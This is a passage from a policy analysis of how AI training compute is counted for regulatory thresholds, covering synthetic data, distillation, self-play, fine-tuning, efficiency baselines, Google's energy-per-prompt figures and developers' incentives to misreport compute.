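Erben and colleagues would therefore treat generating synthetic text as dataset preparation. A developer can store the text for years and use it to train several unrelated models, much as it can with human-written text. They also note that an auditor can't easily tell from a dataset which passages a model wrote, let alone which model. But they acknowledge that the preamble to the EU's AI Act, the law that sets the threshold, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

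The Commission followed the preamble in counting the forward passes used to generate any synthetic data that the public can't access, including output the developer discarded. In the guidelines' example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the developer needed them to find the 10.

Generating the samples a developer discards can take more computing than generating the ones it keeps. If the invented developer kept one sample in ten, the retained data would account for only 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting just those samples would give a total of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold, while counting every sample would give 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above it. Erben and colleagues point out that the rejection rate depends on how strict the developer's quality filter is, so two datasets of the same size can take very different amounts of computing to produce. This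 makes it impossible to estimate the computing used from the finished dataset, but a developer that logs its generation jobs can add up what they used.

Industry asked the Commission to drop the requirement. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that the compute spent on synthetic data is not directly connected to the data in the final training mix. It says a whole synthetic dataset is unlikely to end up in the mix, and developers can't technically isolate the compute behind the parts that do. The final guidelines kept the requirement.

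Counting every sample answers much of this objection, because a developer needs to trace individual samples only if the rule excludes discarded ones. Datasets shared by several models are harder to handle. If the invented developer used the same synthetic data for five models and assigned each a fifth of the operations used to produce it, this model's share would be 4 × 10²³ and its total 9.9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. The guidelines' annex has no rule for dividing shared computing. Its wording suggests that the full amount counts toward each model, in which case a regulator who added up the five totals would count the same operations five times.

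The exemption for public data creates another difficulty. The Commission made it because developers may be unable to tell public synthetic text from other public text. That makes sense for a developer that collected its text from the internet, but the exemption as written doesn't depend on who published the data. If the invented developer put its own synthetic dataset online before training, it could argue that the 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP no longer count and that its total is back to 9.5 × 10²⁴, with no change to the model. Competitors could then use the dataset too, but a developer close to the threshold might prefer that to the legal duties.

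Casper and colleagues anticipated this kind of manoeuvre. They also exempt openly available resources, but suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before it began work on the model. They treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so that two partners can't avoid the count by splitting a project and publishing the half-finished model.

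A developer that buys synthetic data, or generates it by sending requests to another company's model, has no chip logs to consult. Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate based on the price, because the invoice is easy to audit even when the number of operations is unknown. They would also set a separate threshold for spending. Paying human writers for data instead of using synthetic data takes almost no compute but costs much more money, so a developer would find it harder to stay under both limits than under either one.

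### Teacher models and distillation

In distillation, a model called the student learns from another model called the teacher. The student can be much better than expected from its own training run alone, because it also benefits from the computing used to make the teacher.

Casper and colleagues regard this as the most serious loophole in narrow accounting. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They say that DeepSeek trained it partly by distilling a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and that the widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the cost of R1. DeepSeek itself excluded earlier research and experiments from the figure. The budget wasn't false, but many people who repeated it mistook the cost of one training run for the cost of developing the model.

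Casper and colleagues cite papers from 2024 for V3 and 2025 for R1, so V3 must have learned from a version of R1 that DeepSeek hadn't yet described in public. DeepSeek also built the published R1 on V3's base model. Adding the published R1's full training compute to V3's would therefore count V3's pre-training (the long first stage on general text) twice. A wide boundary needs a rule for models that help to train each other, or its totals will exceed the number of operations actually performed.

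According to Casper and colleagues, the Commission's draft guidelines supported counting teacher models, but the final version explicitly excludes the compute used to train them. If the teacher generates private training data for the student, the student's total still includes the forward passes that produced the data. In the invented example, the Commission counts the 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to generate the data but not the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the teacher.

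Leaving the teacher's computing out of the student's total may matter less if the developer also sells the teacher. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the teacher would exceed the European threshold, and the developer would have to notify the Commission. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. A company that kept its teacher in-house could argue that it has no total to report for the teacher, and the teacher's computing would then be missing from both models' reported totals.

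There are good arguments against counting a teacher's compute in full. A student may be far weaker than its teacher. If a developer distilled the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP teacher into a small model with a training run of 10²³ FLOP, the wide boundary would give the small model a total of 2.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 200 times the compute of its own training run. The same duties would then apply to it as to a frontier model, even if it could do little beyond simple tasks such as summarising emails. Erben and colleagues add that nobody has a reliable way to convert a teacher's contribution into a share of its compute. But excluding the teacher's compute altogether would understate what a strong student received.

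The study's rule for distillation depends on the form of the teaching. A teacher can give the student "soft labels", its estimated probabilities for a range of possible answers. The study counts the teacher's forward passes for soft labels because they are part of the student's training loop. It leaves out the computing used to generate ordinary text if that text would be useful for training other models. The teacher's own training would count only if the two models trained each other, as they do in some image generators. The study lists distillation among its unresolved problems. A developer could teach a student much the same thing through soft labels or stored text, but only the soft labels would add the teacher's operations to the student's total.

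Sometimes the disputed operations are too few to matter. Erben and colleagues worked through preference training for Tülu 405B, an adapted version of Llama 3.1 405B from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers collected answers to a set of prompts from Tülu and from several outside models, had another model grade them, and paired useful answers with less useful ones. They then trained Tülu to favour the better answer in each pair while a frozen copy of the model served as a reference. The training took 6 operations per parameter per token and the frozen copy another 2. With 405 billion parameters and about 150 million tokens, this gives

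8 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10⁸) ≈ 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The original model took about 4 × 10²⁵, or 80,000 times as much, so counting the frozen copy makes no practical difference to the total. Yet the procedure used very little computing to raise the model's average score on a set of tests modestly, from 58.2 to 61.2.

### When most of the work is practice

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go entirely through games against itself. For each move, its neural network suggested where to play, and a search procedure explored many possible continuations to find a better choice. The developers used these better choices as training examples, which made the network stronger, and the stronger network then produced better examples.

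Erben and colleagues estimate that generating one move by this search takes about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and that training the network on that move takes about 10¹¹. The search used 540 times as much compute as the training but didn't change any parameters. A rule that counted only the operations used to update parameters would therefore leave out 99.8% of the compute.

That is why the study has a second question. The positions came from the program's own play at a particular stage, and would have been much less useful for training a different model. Under the study's rule, the search counts because its results depended on the model's current state. The Commission would also count such a search for a general-purpose model, since the positions are synthetic data and the developer didn't publish them.

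AlphaGo Zero only plays Go, so a compute threshold for general-purpose models would not apply to it. But developers of language models increasingly use a similar loop. They have the model attempt a maths problem many times, check the answers and train it on the successful attempts. If a language model had the same ratio of practice to parameter updates as AlphaGo Zero, a developer could use 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP on practice before the updates alone reached 10²⁵ FLOP. Nothing in the study suggests that current language models have a ratio this high, but counting only the updates leaves out more compute as developers shift training from copying text to practising.

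The distinction between practice and reusable data may also be weak. A worked solution to a maths problem depends on the model that wrote it, which is a reason to count it under Erben and colleagues' test, but another developer could also train on it, which is a reason not to. The study resolves the case of Go, where the positions lost most of their value outside the program, but it is less clear about a correct proof that any model could learn from.

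### Fine-tuning, mergers and small exemptions

All four rules that directly address fine-tuning would count it, though Casper and colleagues' version makes an exception for safety work. For a long time, fine-tuning added little to the total. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1% of pre-training. That changed with DeepSeek-R1, which used about 20% of its compute in the stages after pre-training. If the invented developer had left out that share of its 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it would have reported only 7.6 × 10²⁴.

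Fine-tuning can also continue after release. The European Commission treats every later change by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, and expects the developer to keep tracking the total compute. A model released at 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore cross the 10²⁵ threshold a year later, after several updates totaling just over 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The Frontier Model Forum would limit the paperwork by having developers report only the best variant of each base model in a six-month period.

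Setting a rule is harder when someone starts from another company's finished model. Under SB 53's definition, as Orrick describes it, the total includes the original run, so even a tiny amount of fine-tuning on a model above 10²⁶ FLOP produces another model above 10²⁶ FLOP. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A small adjustment to a very large model would not have produced a newly covered model by that route.

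Developers sometimes combine models they have already trained, and counting rules can then give totals that differ by a factor of ten. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and joins them into one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission would count the training behind all the combined parameters, a total of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Frontier Model Forum also seems to favour a full count if the developer then trains the combined model as a whole. Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest of the ten, 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because joining models doesn't multiply their abilities. Leaving aside any joint training, the first total is far above the European threshold and the second is just below it. Erben and colleagues concede that a developer could hide compute this way, but they found no evidence that anyone was doing so.

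The study is even more lenient if the developer never merges the models and instead sends each question to the most suitable one. Both the study and the Forum would then treat them as separate models with separate totals. A user might find it hard to tell ten merged models from ten models behind a single chat window.

Small exemptions can also determine whether a model near a compute threshold counts as exceeding it. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor activities that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for the details. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and a model's full total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with minor activities making up 19% of it. If the developer leaves them out of the total as well as the detailed records, it reports 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. Erben and colleagues consider 20% acceptable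 because compute thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten, but an omission of that size still matters when a model is this close to the threshold.

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines* warns that if the law adds together the computing used for a base model and its later modifications, a developer just below the threshold may avoid small safety improvements to stay below it. Casper and colleagues' exemption for safety work would remove that incentive. Erben and colleagues oppose judging techniques by their purpose, because training that makes a model safer often also makes it more capable. Teaching a model to follow instructions reliably is one example. Casper and colleagues accept that the distinction is unclear, and would require the developer to justify each exemption in a report that outsiders can audit.

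### Is the boundary another counterfactual?

Some boundary rules bring a question like the one behind forest baselines into compute accounting, while others avoid it.

"Would this model exist without that run?" is a counterfactual question. Suppose the invented developer spent part of its 10²⁵ FLOP of experiments on finding a better order for the training data. Without those experiments, it might have built a weaker model, found the same order in a published paper a month later, or hired someone who knew it. The logs record how much computing the experiments used, but not which of these would have happened.

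Whether a run updated the model's weights (the parameters that training adjusts) is a question about what happened, not a counterfactual. An engineer can answer it by following the chain of saved versions back from the released model. A run that isn't in the chain didn't contribute any parameters. Whether a run produced data that the developer used in training is also a factual question, since the files either went into the training mix or didn't. Someone could falsify the records, but both questions would still have true answers.

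The Commission's general rule, to count whatever contributed to capabilities, leans toward the counterfactual side. It counts all 100 samples because the 90 rejects were necessary to find the 10 good ones. By the same logic, developers should count failed experiments that were necessary to find the successful recipe. The guidelines stop short of this by excluding computing that contributed through human learning. Rejected samples count when a filter picks the best ones, but five failed runs don't count when a researcher looks at them and designs a better sixth. This distinction is somewhat arbitrary, but it replaces a question about causes with one that a regulator can mostly answer from records.

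Erben and colleagues' version has a similar weakness. Their first question is about a recorded event, but they also exclude computation that a developer "could" have performed at any time without affecting the training outcome. Strictly, that is a claim about a training run that never took place, but engineers can usually settle it by checking whether the computation used the partially trained model.

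The widest rule counts all the computing the developer used, so nobody has to judge which runs were necessary. But the runs still have to be assigned to models. A large company runs experiments that benefit all its later models, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such basic research is a grey area. If four models benefit from 10²⁵ FLOP of experiments, the company could count the whole amount toward each of them, divide it equally, or assign it all to a project it never releases. Casper and colleagues' safety exemption also requires a counterfactual judgment about whether the model would have been just as capable without the safety training.

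Even so, these disputes are easier to settle than those over forest baselines, because each disputed run has a measured size. Casper and colleagues propose that developers file a report with a description, calculation and total for each activity. A regulator could then recalculate the overall total under any of the five rules.

Itemising requires the developer to keep activities separate, which isn't always easy. Chip logs record how heavily a chip was used but not for which technique. Erben and colleagues say that developers might need to run counted and uncounted compute on separate hardware, and they therefore advise regulators not to exclude particular techniques. Their own list of exclusions, which covers reusable synthetic data and the training of most auxiliary models, seems to conflict with this advice.

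### What each boundary costs as a guide to capability

Training compute is only a proxy for risk, so a rule for which runs to count may be easy to verify and still be a bad choice if the resulting total is a poor guide to what the model can do.

The narrow boundary has the best evidence. Erben and colleagues cite an analysis of 231 language models in which those with more training compute were better at predicting text. They describe a relationship with pre-training compute, excluding failed runs and experiments. None of the five documents tests whether a wider total would predict capability better.

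But the narrow boundary also misses techniques that are weakening the relationship between compute and ability. A distilled model, which learns from another model's outputs, can have the same compute total as an ordinary model but very different abilities. In the study, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a test of school maths after fine-tuning on synthetic data, which used only about 2% as much compute as its original training. Counting that 2% would hardly change the total. The high-quality data presumably mattered more, but a boundary based on parameter updates excludes the model that generated it.

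A wide boundary would count the teacher model's computing, but it would also include operations that contributed nothing to the released model. Suppose two developers carry out the same final run of 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and get equally capable models. The first succeeds at the first attempt, while the second had already thrown away 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of work after finding a bug halfway through an earlier run. Under the widest rule, the second developer's model has a total of 1.35 × 10²⁵ FLOP and exceeds the European threshold, while the first developer's doesn't. The same rule would make a developer that runs many careful experiments look more dangerous than one that copies a published recipe. The wide total is less informative about a particular model, but it is arguably a better measure of a company's resources, which a regulator might reasonably want to know.

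The Commission's compromise counts the computing used to generate private synthetic data, but not the computing used to train teacher models or run failed research. This includes the self-practice that a pure parameter rule would miss, and avoids punishing developers for bad luck. Its main weakness is that it omits the teacher's training in distillation, which gives developers their best opportunity to move computing out of the total. The invented developer could train a bigger teacher, have it write less but better data, and shorten the student's final run. The official total would fall even if the company spent more on computing.

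All five boundaries leave out the computing that a model uses to answer questions after release. Many recent models can do better on a hard problem by working on it for longer, or by trying several solutions and picking the best. Erben and colleagues exclude this extra computing from training thresholds because it happens when someone uses the model, but they would count the same techniques if the developer used them during training. A model with a modest training total may therefore perform like a much larger one if its users pay for enough computing time.

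## When do efficiency claims depend on an unobserved baseline?

AI developers often describe a new training method by the computing it saves, saying, for example, that it reaches the same capability with a quarter of the compute. Chip logs can show how many operations the new run took, but the claim also depends on how many the old method would have taken to reach the same result. That second number is usually an estimate, like the baseline for a forest carbon offset.

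Researchers express such gains as effective compute. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) explains the idea with a simple case. If new methods each year let developers reach a fixed level of performance with half as much compute as the year before, effective compute doubles every 12 months. For a single run,

efficiency gain = operations the old method would have needed / operations the new method used

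A training run's effective compute is the number of operations it used multiplied by its efficiency gain. That gain is the estimated number of operations an older method would have needed for the same result, divided by the number the new run used. The new run's operations cancel out when the two are multiplied, leaving only the estimate for the older method. A developer that reports effective compute is therefore reporting only that estimate, however carefully it measured its own chips.

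### What a weak baseline does to the claim

Suppose a developer reaches a certain test score with 10²⁵ FLOP and estimates that the old method would have needed 4 × 10²⁵. The developer made that estimate by running the old method on small models with default settings and extrapolating the results. If an engineer had spent a few months tuning the old method, it might have needed only 2 × 10²⁵.

| | Old method with default settings | Old method, well tuned |
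|---|---|---|
| Operations the old method would have needed | 4 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Operations the new method used | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Efficiency gain | 4 times | 2 times |
| Operations saved | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |

If a system uses half as many operations as its baseline, doubling the baseline doubles the efficiency gain but triples the number of operations saved. Savings, like forest credits, are calculated by subtracting from the baseline. "Twice as efficient" is therefore a safer claim than a number of operations saved. Converting the gain into avoided electricity or emissions requires the same subtraction.

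### When somebody has already run the old method

Some efficiency claims compare new measurements with a measured baseline. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes a 2020 study in which Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 popular image-recognition models and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, a landmark model from 2012. They found that the requirement had fallen 44-fold, and they didn't have to guess the baseline because AlexNet was an existing model.

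In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, uses "catch-up progress" to mean how quickly later developers can match an existing result with less compute. Efficiency at the frontier is harder to measure because the old method never reached the results being measured. MIRI writes that measuring frontier progress since 2012 "invokes a counterfactual in which somebody in 2012 massively scales up training compute".

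MIRI gives a recent example of catch-up. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B about seven and a half months later, using roughly a tenth of the training compute. Both models exist, so the comparison needs no counterfactual. But the newer model writes much longer answers and costs more to run, which may offset part of the savings from training. Catch-up can also take less compute because a developer relies on distillation or synthetic data from an existing model.

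The choice of target also affects the measured efficiency gain. Epoch AI notes that better methods appear to matter little when the target is easy, because a slightly larger run of the old method would be enough to reach it. When the target is hard, the old method might need an enormous run or never get there, so better methods appear to explain almost all of the improvement. A developer that picks the test and the passing score can therefore influence its own measured gain even if it reports its computing accurately.

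### Why estimates of yearly progress differ so much

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) covered models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that effective compute doubled every 8.4 months, or a little under threefold a year. The same lead author later worked on a new estimate that came out twice as high. To make it, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed that

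capability = *k* × log(compute) + *b*

where *k* is how much the score rises when a developer adds compute without changing its method, and *b* is the quality of the method. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, a developer can reach the same score with a smaller log(compute), lower by Δ*b* / *k*. The compute requirement therefore falls by a factor of *e* to the power Δ*b* / *k*. With their averages, this gives

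*e*^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 times less compute a year

The unobserved baseline is what an old method would have achieved with more compute, which the formula represents with *k*. To estimate *k*, the researchers needed models of different sizes that one developer had trained in the same way. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The Llama 2 models gave a *k* of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly gain, while the Llama 3.1 models gave 0.12 and a 20-fold gain. When *k* is lower, the formula attributes less of the observed progress to extra compute and more to better methods. With statistical error in each family included, the estimates range from no gain to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

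MIRI worked directly from finished models, using compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. At each of a series of score levels, it fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any before them. The median line showed a 16-fold fall in compute a year. An average that MIRI weighted by judgement showed a 57-fold fall, which MIRI rounds to 60.

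One score level accounts for much of the gap between 16 and 57. At 45 points, the compute requirement seemed to be falling about 30,000-fold a year, but that estimate is based on six models released within seven months. If MIRI had left this level out and kept its other weights, the average would have been about 25-fold. The first of the six models was xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute, and MIRI acknowledges that training methods didn't improve that much in a week.

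In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader argued that the results varied too widely for the method to be reliable. When MIRI included compute estimates it trusted less, the line for one score level fell by a factor of more than 10¹⁶ a year. MIRI had given that score level no weight, and replied that the evidence still pointed to a rate well above threefold a year. The reader suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were driving the result, but removing them lowered the average only to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The reader accepted that threefold was too low for catch-up, but thought MIRI's estimate was too high, partly because newer developers may train their models to do well on the tests.

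| Estimate | Coverage | Yearly fall in compute | Stated range | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | Image models | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 10 times | 30 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 times | 28 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Record-setting models, without distilled ones | 6 times | 1 to 50 times | 15 months |
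| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 times | 2 to 200 times, as a forecast | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 57 times | 2 to 200 times, as a forecast | 7 months |

The first two papers give doubling times, which the table converts into yearly rates. The last column shows how the disagreement between estimates affects a compute threshold. If a capability now takes 10²⁶ FLOP, developers could reach it with 10²⁵ FLOP after more than two years by one estimate, or after seven months by another.

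The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 paper covers only pre-training, while MIRI's test scores also reflect fine-tuning and other later stages. Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models because another model's compute had contributed to their abilities. MIRI kept them, arguing that future developers will also learn from existing models. It also used each model's best score, even if the model worked on each answer for a long time, without counting the extra computing. MIRI's figure may therefore be a fair guide to how fast capabilities spread to developers with less compute, but it overstates how much training methods have improved.

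Anyone can check a catch-up estimate. MIRI predicted that by 29 September 2026 some developer would reach 65 points on the index with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimated for an earlier DeepSeek model at that level. To check this, a reader needs a list of trained models and their scores on the same version of the index. A claim about the frontier can't be checked this way, because it depends on old-method runs that don't exist.

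### Can developers rerun the old method?

AI developers can measure part of an efficiency baseline by training two models on the same data, changing only the method, and comparing how much compute each needs. This is the main difference from a forest baseline, which can't be measured this way because nobody can grow a second copy of a forest and leave it unprotected.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token after another. They also removed newer components from the Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

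The individual gains multiply to a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but a Transformer with all the improvements needed only 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. The effects of some improvements evidently overlap. A company that multiplies its separate efficiency gains could therefore overstate the total almost threefold, even if it measured each one correctly.

The experiments also showed why a small rerun may not settle a claim about a large model. The Transformer's 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM was for an easy target. At a harder target, which takes more compute to reach, the same Transformer's gain was 29-fold. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B has about 14,000 times as many. To estimate the gain for large models, Gundlach and colleagues had to extend their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023.

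| Basis | Efficiency gain over the decade or so to 2023 |
|---|---|
| Small experiments, plus published estimates for improvements not tested | 76 times |
| The same experiments extended to 2023 compute levels | 3,360 times |
| Statistical estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 22,000 times |

The first two rows are based on the same experiments, though the second includes fewer of the published estimates. A small developer and a large one may gain different amounts from the same invention, so the first row does not prove that the 22,000-fold estimate is inflated.

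Extending the curves is risky because small errors in the fit can become large errors in the estimate. Suppose the gain is proportional to compute raised to some power *a*. Training a model with 29 million parameters takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP at the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, so the extension covers about five powers of ten in compute. An error of 0.1 in *a* would change the estimated gain by a factor of 10^(5 × 0.1), or about three.

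Gundlach and colleagues found another problem that more accurate experiments wouldn't fix, which is that the rate of efficiency improvement depends on the baseline. Suppose developers train the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with more compute each time and no new ideas. The design is always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so its advantage over that baseline doesn't grow. Its advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as models get bigger. A developer could truthfully report either rate. The LSTM comparison sounds more impressive, but it doesn't show whether anyone has recently invented a better method.

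Tuning matters in small reruns as well. Engineers long thought that SGD, an older rule for adjusting a model's parameters, was inherently worse for Transformers than its successor, Adam. Gundlach and colleagues cite a later study that found only a very small difference once SGD had the right settings. They accept that better settings might also narrow the gap they measured for LSTMs. A rerun puts an upper limit on the compute the old method needs, and therefore on the efficiency gain of a given new run. Rivals can lower that limit by finding settings that let the old method use less compute. Forest evaluators have no comparable way to lower an inflated estimate.

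Rerunning the old method at full scale would settle more, but developers have little reason to pay for it. In the example above, the rerun would take two to four times as much compute as the run it was meant to check. The higher figure is roughly what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Finding good settings might take several attempts. Developers can instead test both methods at a range of smaller sizes and see whether the gain grows or shrinks. Their later large run then shows whether they predicted the new method's performance correctly, but their prediction for the old method remains untested.

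Developers also have to decide what counts as the old method. If a developer trains its old design on the new data, the measured gain will reflect only the new design, but if it trains the old design on the old data, the gain will also include the effect of the data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the improvement may come from better training data rather than new algorithms, and warns that relaxing some assumptions could change existing estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Gundlach and colleagues didn't run experiments on datasets, so their results can't separate the effects of data and algorithms.

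### Google's energy per prompt

Some efficiency claims use a measurement from a year earlier as their baseline. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, 33 times less than a year earlier, which implies an earlier figure of about 8 watt-hours.

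The study gives a narrower figure of 0.10 watt-hours, which covers only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres. Averaged over all of Google's data centres, the chips used 0.14. Ordinary processors and memory added 0.06, idle machines kept ready for busy periods 0.02, and cooling and other overhead 0.02. Even the wider figure leaves out training, users' devices and the networks outside Google's control. Anyone who compared one company's narrow figure with another's wide one could wrongly credit the first with better technology when it had only counted less of the energy.

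Google divides the 33-fold reduction into a 23-fold improvement from its models and a 1.4-fold improvement from keeping its machines busier. (These multiply to 32, and rounding explains the difference.) The total comes from comparing two measurements, but the division is partly counterfactual because it depends on how much energy the newer system would have used with the older models. Google could test this by running the old models on recent prompts. Some of the improvement came from distilled models, and the measurement excludes the energy Google spent training their teacher models.

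The median can also exaggerate a gradual change. Google ranks its models by average energy per prompt and reports the figure for the model that handles the middle prompt. If, for example, a large model uses 5 watt-hours per prompt and a small one uses 0.25, the median is 5 when the small model handles 49% of prompts and 0.25 when it handles 51%. The median falls 20-fold, although average energy per prompt falls by only about 4%. Google chose the median because a few very demanding prompts distort the average, and the median is a reasonable way to describe a typical prompt. But a 33-fold fall in the median doesn't mean that total energy use would have fallen 33-fold with the same number of prompts.

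Emissions per prompt fell even more, by a factor of 44, partly because of the clean electricity that Google bought.

| Grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions of the local power grids | 366 | 345 |
| Deduction for clean electricity bought | 231 | 251 |
| Figure Google used | 135 | 94 |

Google applied the 2023 figure for emissions per unit of electricity to May 2024 and the 2024 figure to May 2025. The figure it used fell by 30%, but emissions per unit from the local grids fell by only 6%. With the grid figures, electricity for the median prompt in May 2025 would account for 0.083 grams of emissions rather than 0.023. The overall reduction, including emissions from making the hardware, would be about 35-fold rather than 44-fold.

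Google can prove that it bought the electricity, but the purchase is additional only if it led someone to generate more clean power than they otherwise would have. The same test applied to the Chinese wind farms.

### Anthropic's test for a twofold speed-up

Anthropic also has to estimate how fast its research would have gone without AI. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report published with the model in September, says that internal measures don't show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development". In July, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 5 didn't cross its threshold for a dramatic speed-up due to AI.

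Calculating the speed-up attributable to AI requires knowing how much progress would have happened without it. Suppose a company scores its research progress and gains 12 points in a year. If it would have gained 8 points without AI, the speed-up is 1.5 times. If it would have gained 6, the speed-up is 2 times. The company can calculate its actual gain from its records, but not the gain it would have made without AI. Using the previous year's progress as the baseline doesn't solve this, because a growing company also hires researchers and buys chips.

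Public data show how hard it is to identify the cause of such a change. Ho and colleagues found a break in the trend of their capability scores in April 2024, after which the best models improved 1.95 times as fast. They suggest that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, contributed to the faster progress, but the break came several months before developers released the first of these models. The break doesn't show that AI was speeding up research, either. The test can also give false alarms. When the researchers simulated progress with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average. Requiring a *sustained* speed-up, as Anthropic does, should screen out some false alarms, but it can't identify the cause of a real speed-up.

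Anthropic says external testing was consistent with its conclusion. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Its evidence included tests on five tasks, run over ten business days. One task was a constrained contest to train a small language model quickly. METR drafted its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved it. METR says it didn't set out to verify whether Anthropic had met any specific threshold in its policies. Tests like these can show what a model can do, but they can't directly measure how much more slowly Anthropic would have worked without it.

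A company could test part of the problem by randomly assigning some tasks to staff with AI tools and others to staff without them. The results would still be hard to extend to a whole project. If programming takes 40% of the time in a research project and AI makes it five times faster, the whole project takes 68% as long as before, a speed-up of 1.47 times. Even if AI did the programming instantly, the speed-up would be only 1.67 times unless the other work, such as waiting for experiments to finish, also took less time.

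## Who gains from a false compute figure, and what would expose it?

A forest developer earns more from a larger number of credits, so anyone checking its claim knows to expect overstatement. AI developers give compute figures to regulators, customers and investors, and whether a higher or lower figure helps the developer may depend on which of them receives it. Anyone checking a compute figure therefore first has to ask who it was meant for.

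### Who wants a larger number, and who a smaller one?

| Who reports the figure | What depends on it | Which error pays |
|---|---|---|
| Forest developer | Number of credits to sell | Too high |
| AI developer just above a legal threshold | Extra safety duties | Too low |
| AI developer advertising an efficient method | Reputation for low costs | Too low |
| AI developer looking for investors | Apparent scale | Too high |
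| Company adapting another company's model | Whether it takes on a model developer's duties | Own work too low, or original model too high |
| Developer of the largest model, if the threshold follows the largest known run | Which models the law covers | Either |

Developers are most tempted to understate compute when their true total is just above a legal threshold. A developer with a true total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to leave out about a sixth of it to fall below the European threshold, while one at 4 × 10²⁵, roughly the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, would have to leave out three-quarters.

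European law also gives developers less reason to report a false figure. According to the European Commission, a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can openly argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also apply the duties for models above the threshold to a model below it if that model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

Under the Commission's rule for adapted models, a company that modifies someone else's model can gain from a high compute figure for the original, which it usually can't check. The company takes on a model developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit is 3 × 10²⁴, and a modification that uses 2.5 × 10²⁴ stays below it. The same modification would exceed the limit if the original took only 6 × 10²⁴,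 because a third of that is 2 × 10²⁴.

Apart from the law, companies' incentives depend on reputation. The $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 drew attention because it was so low, although it covered only part of the development work. Companies also publicise scale. Erben and colleagues note that Meta announced the purchase of 350,000 H100 chips. Nothing suggests that the number was false, but a company trying to impress investors has little reason to choose a cautious one. If a developer gives investors a much larger total than it gives a regulator, the regulator can ask why. There may be an honest explanation, since the two totals may cover different runs.

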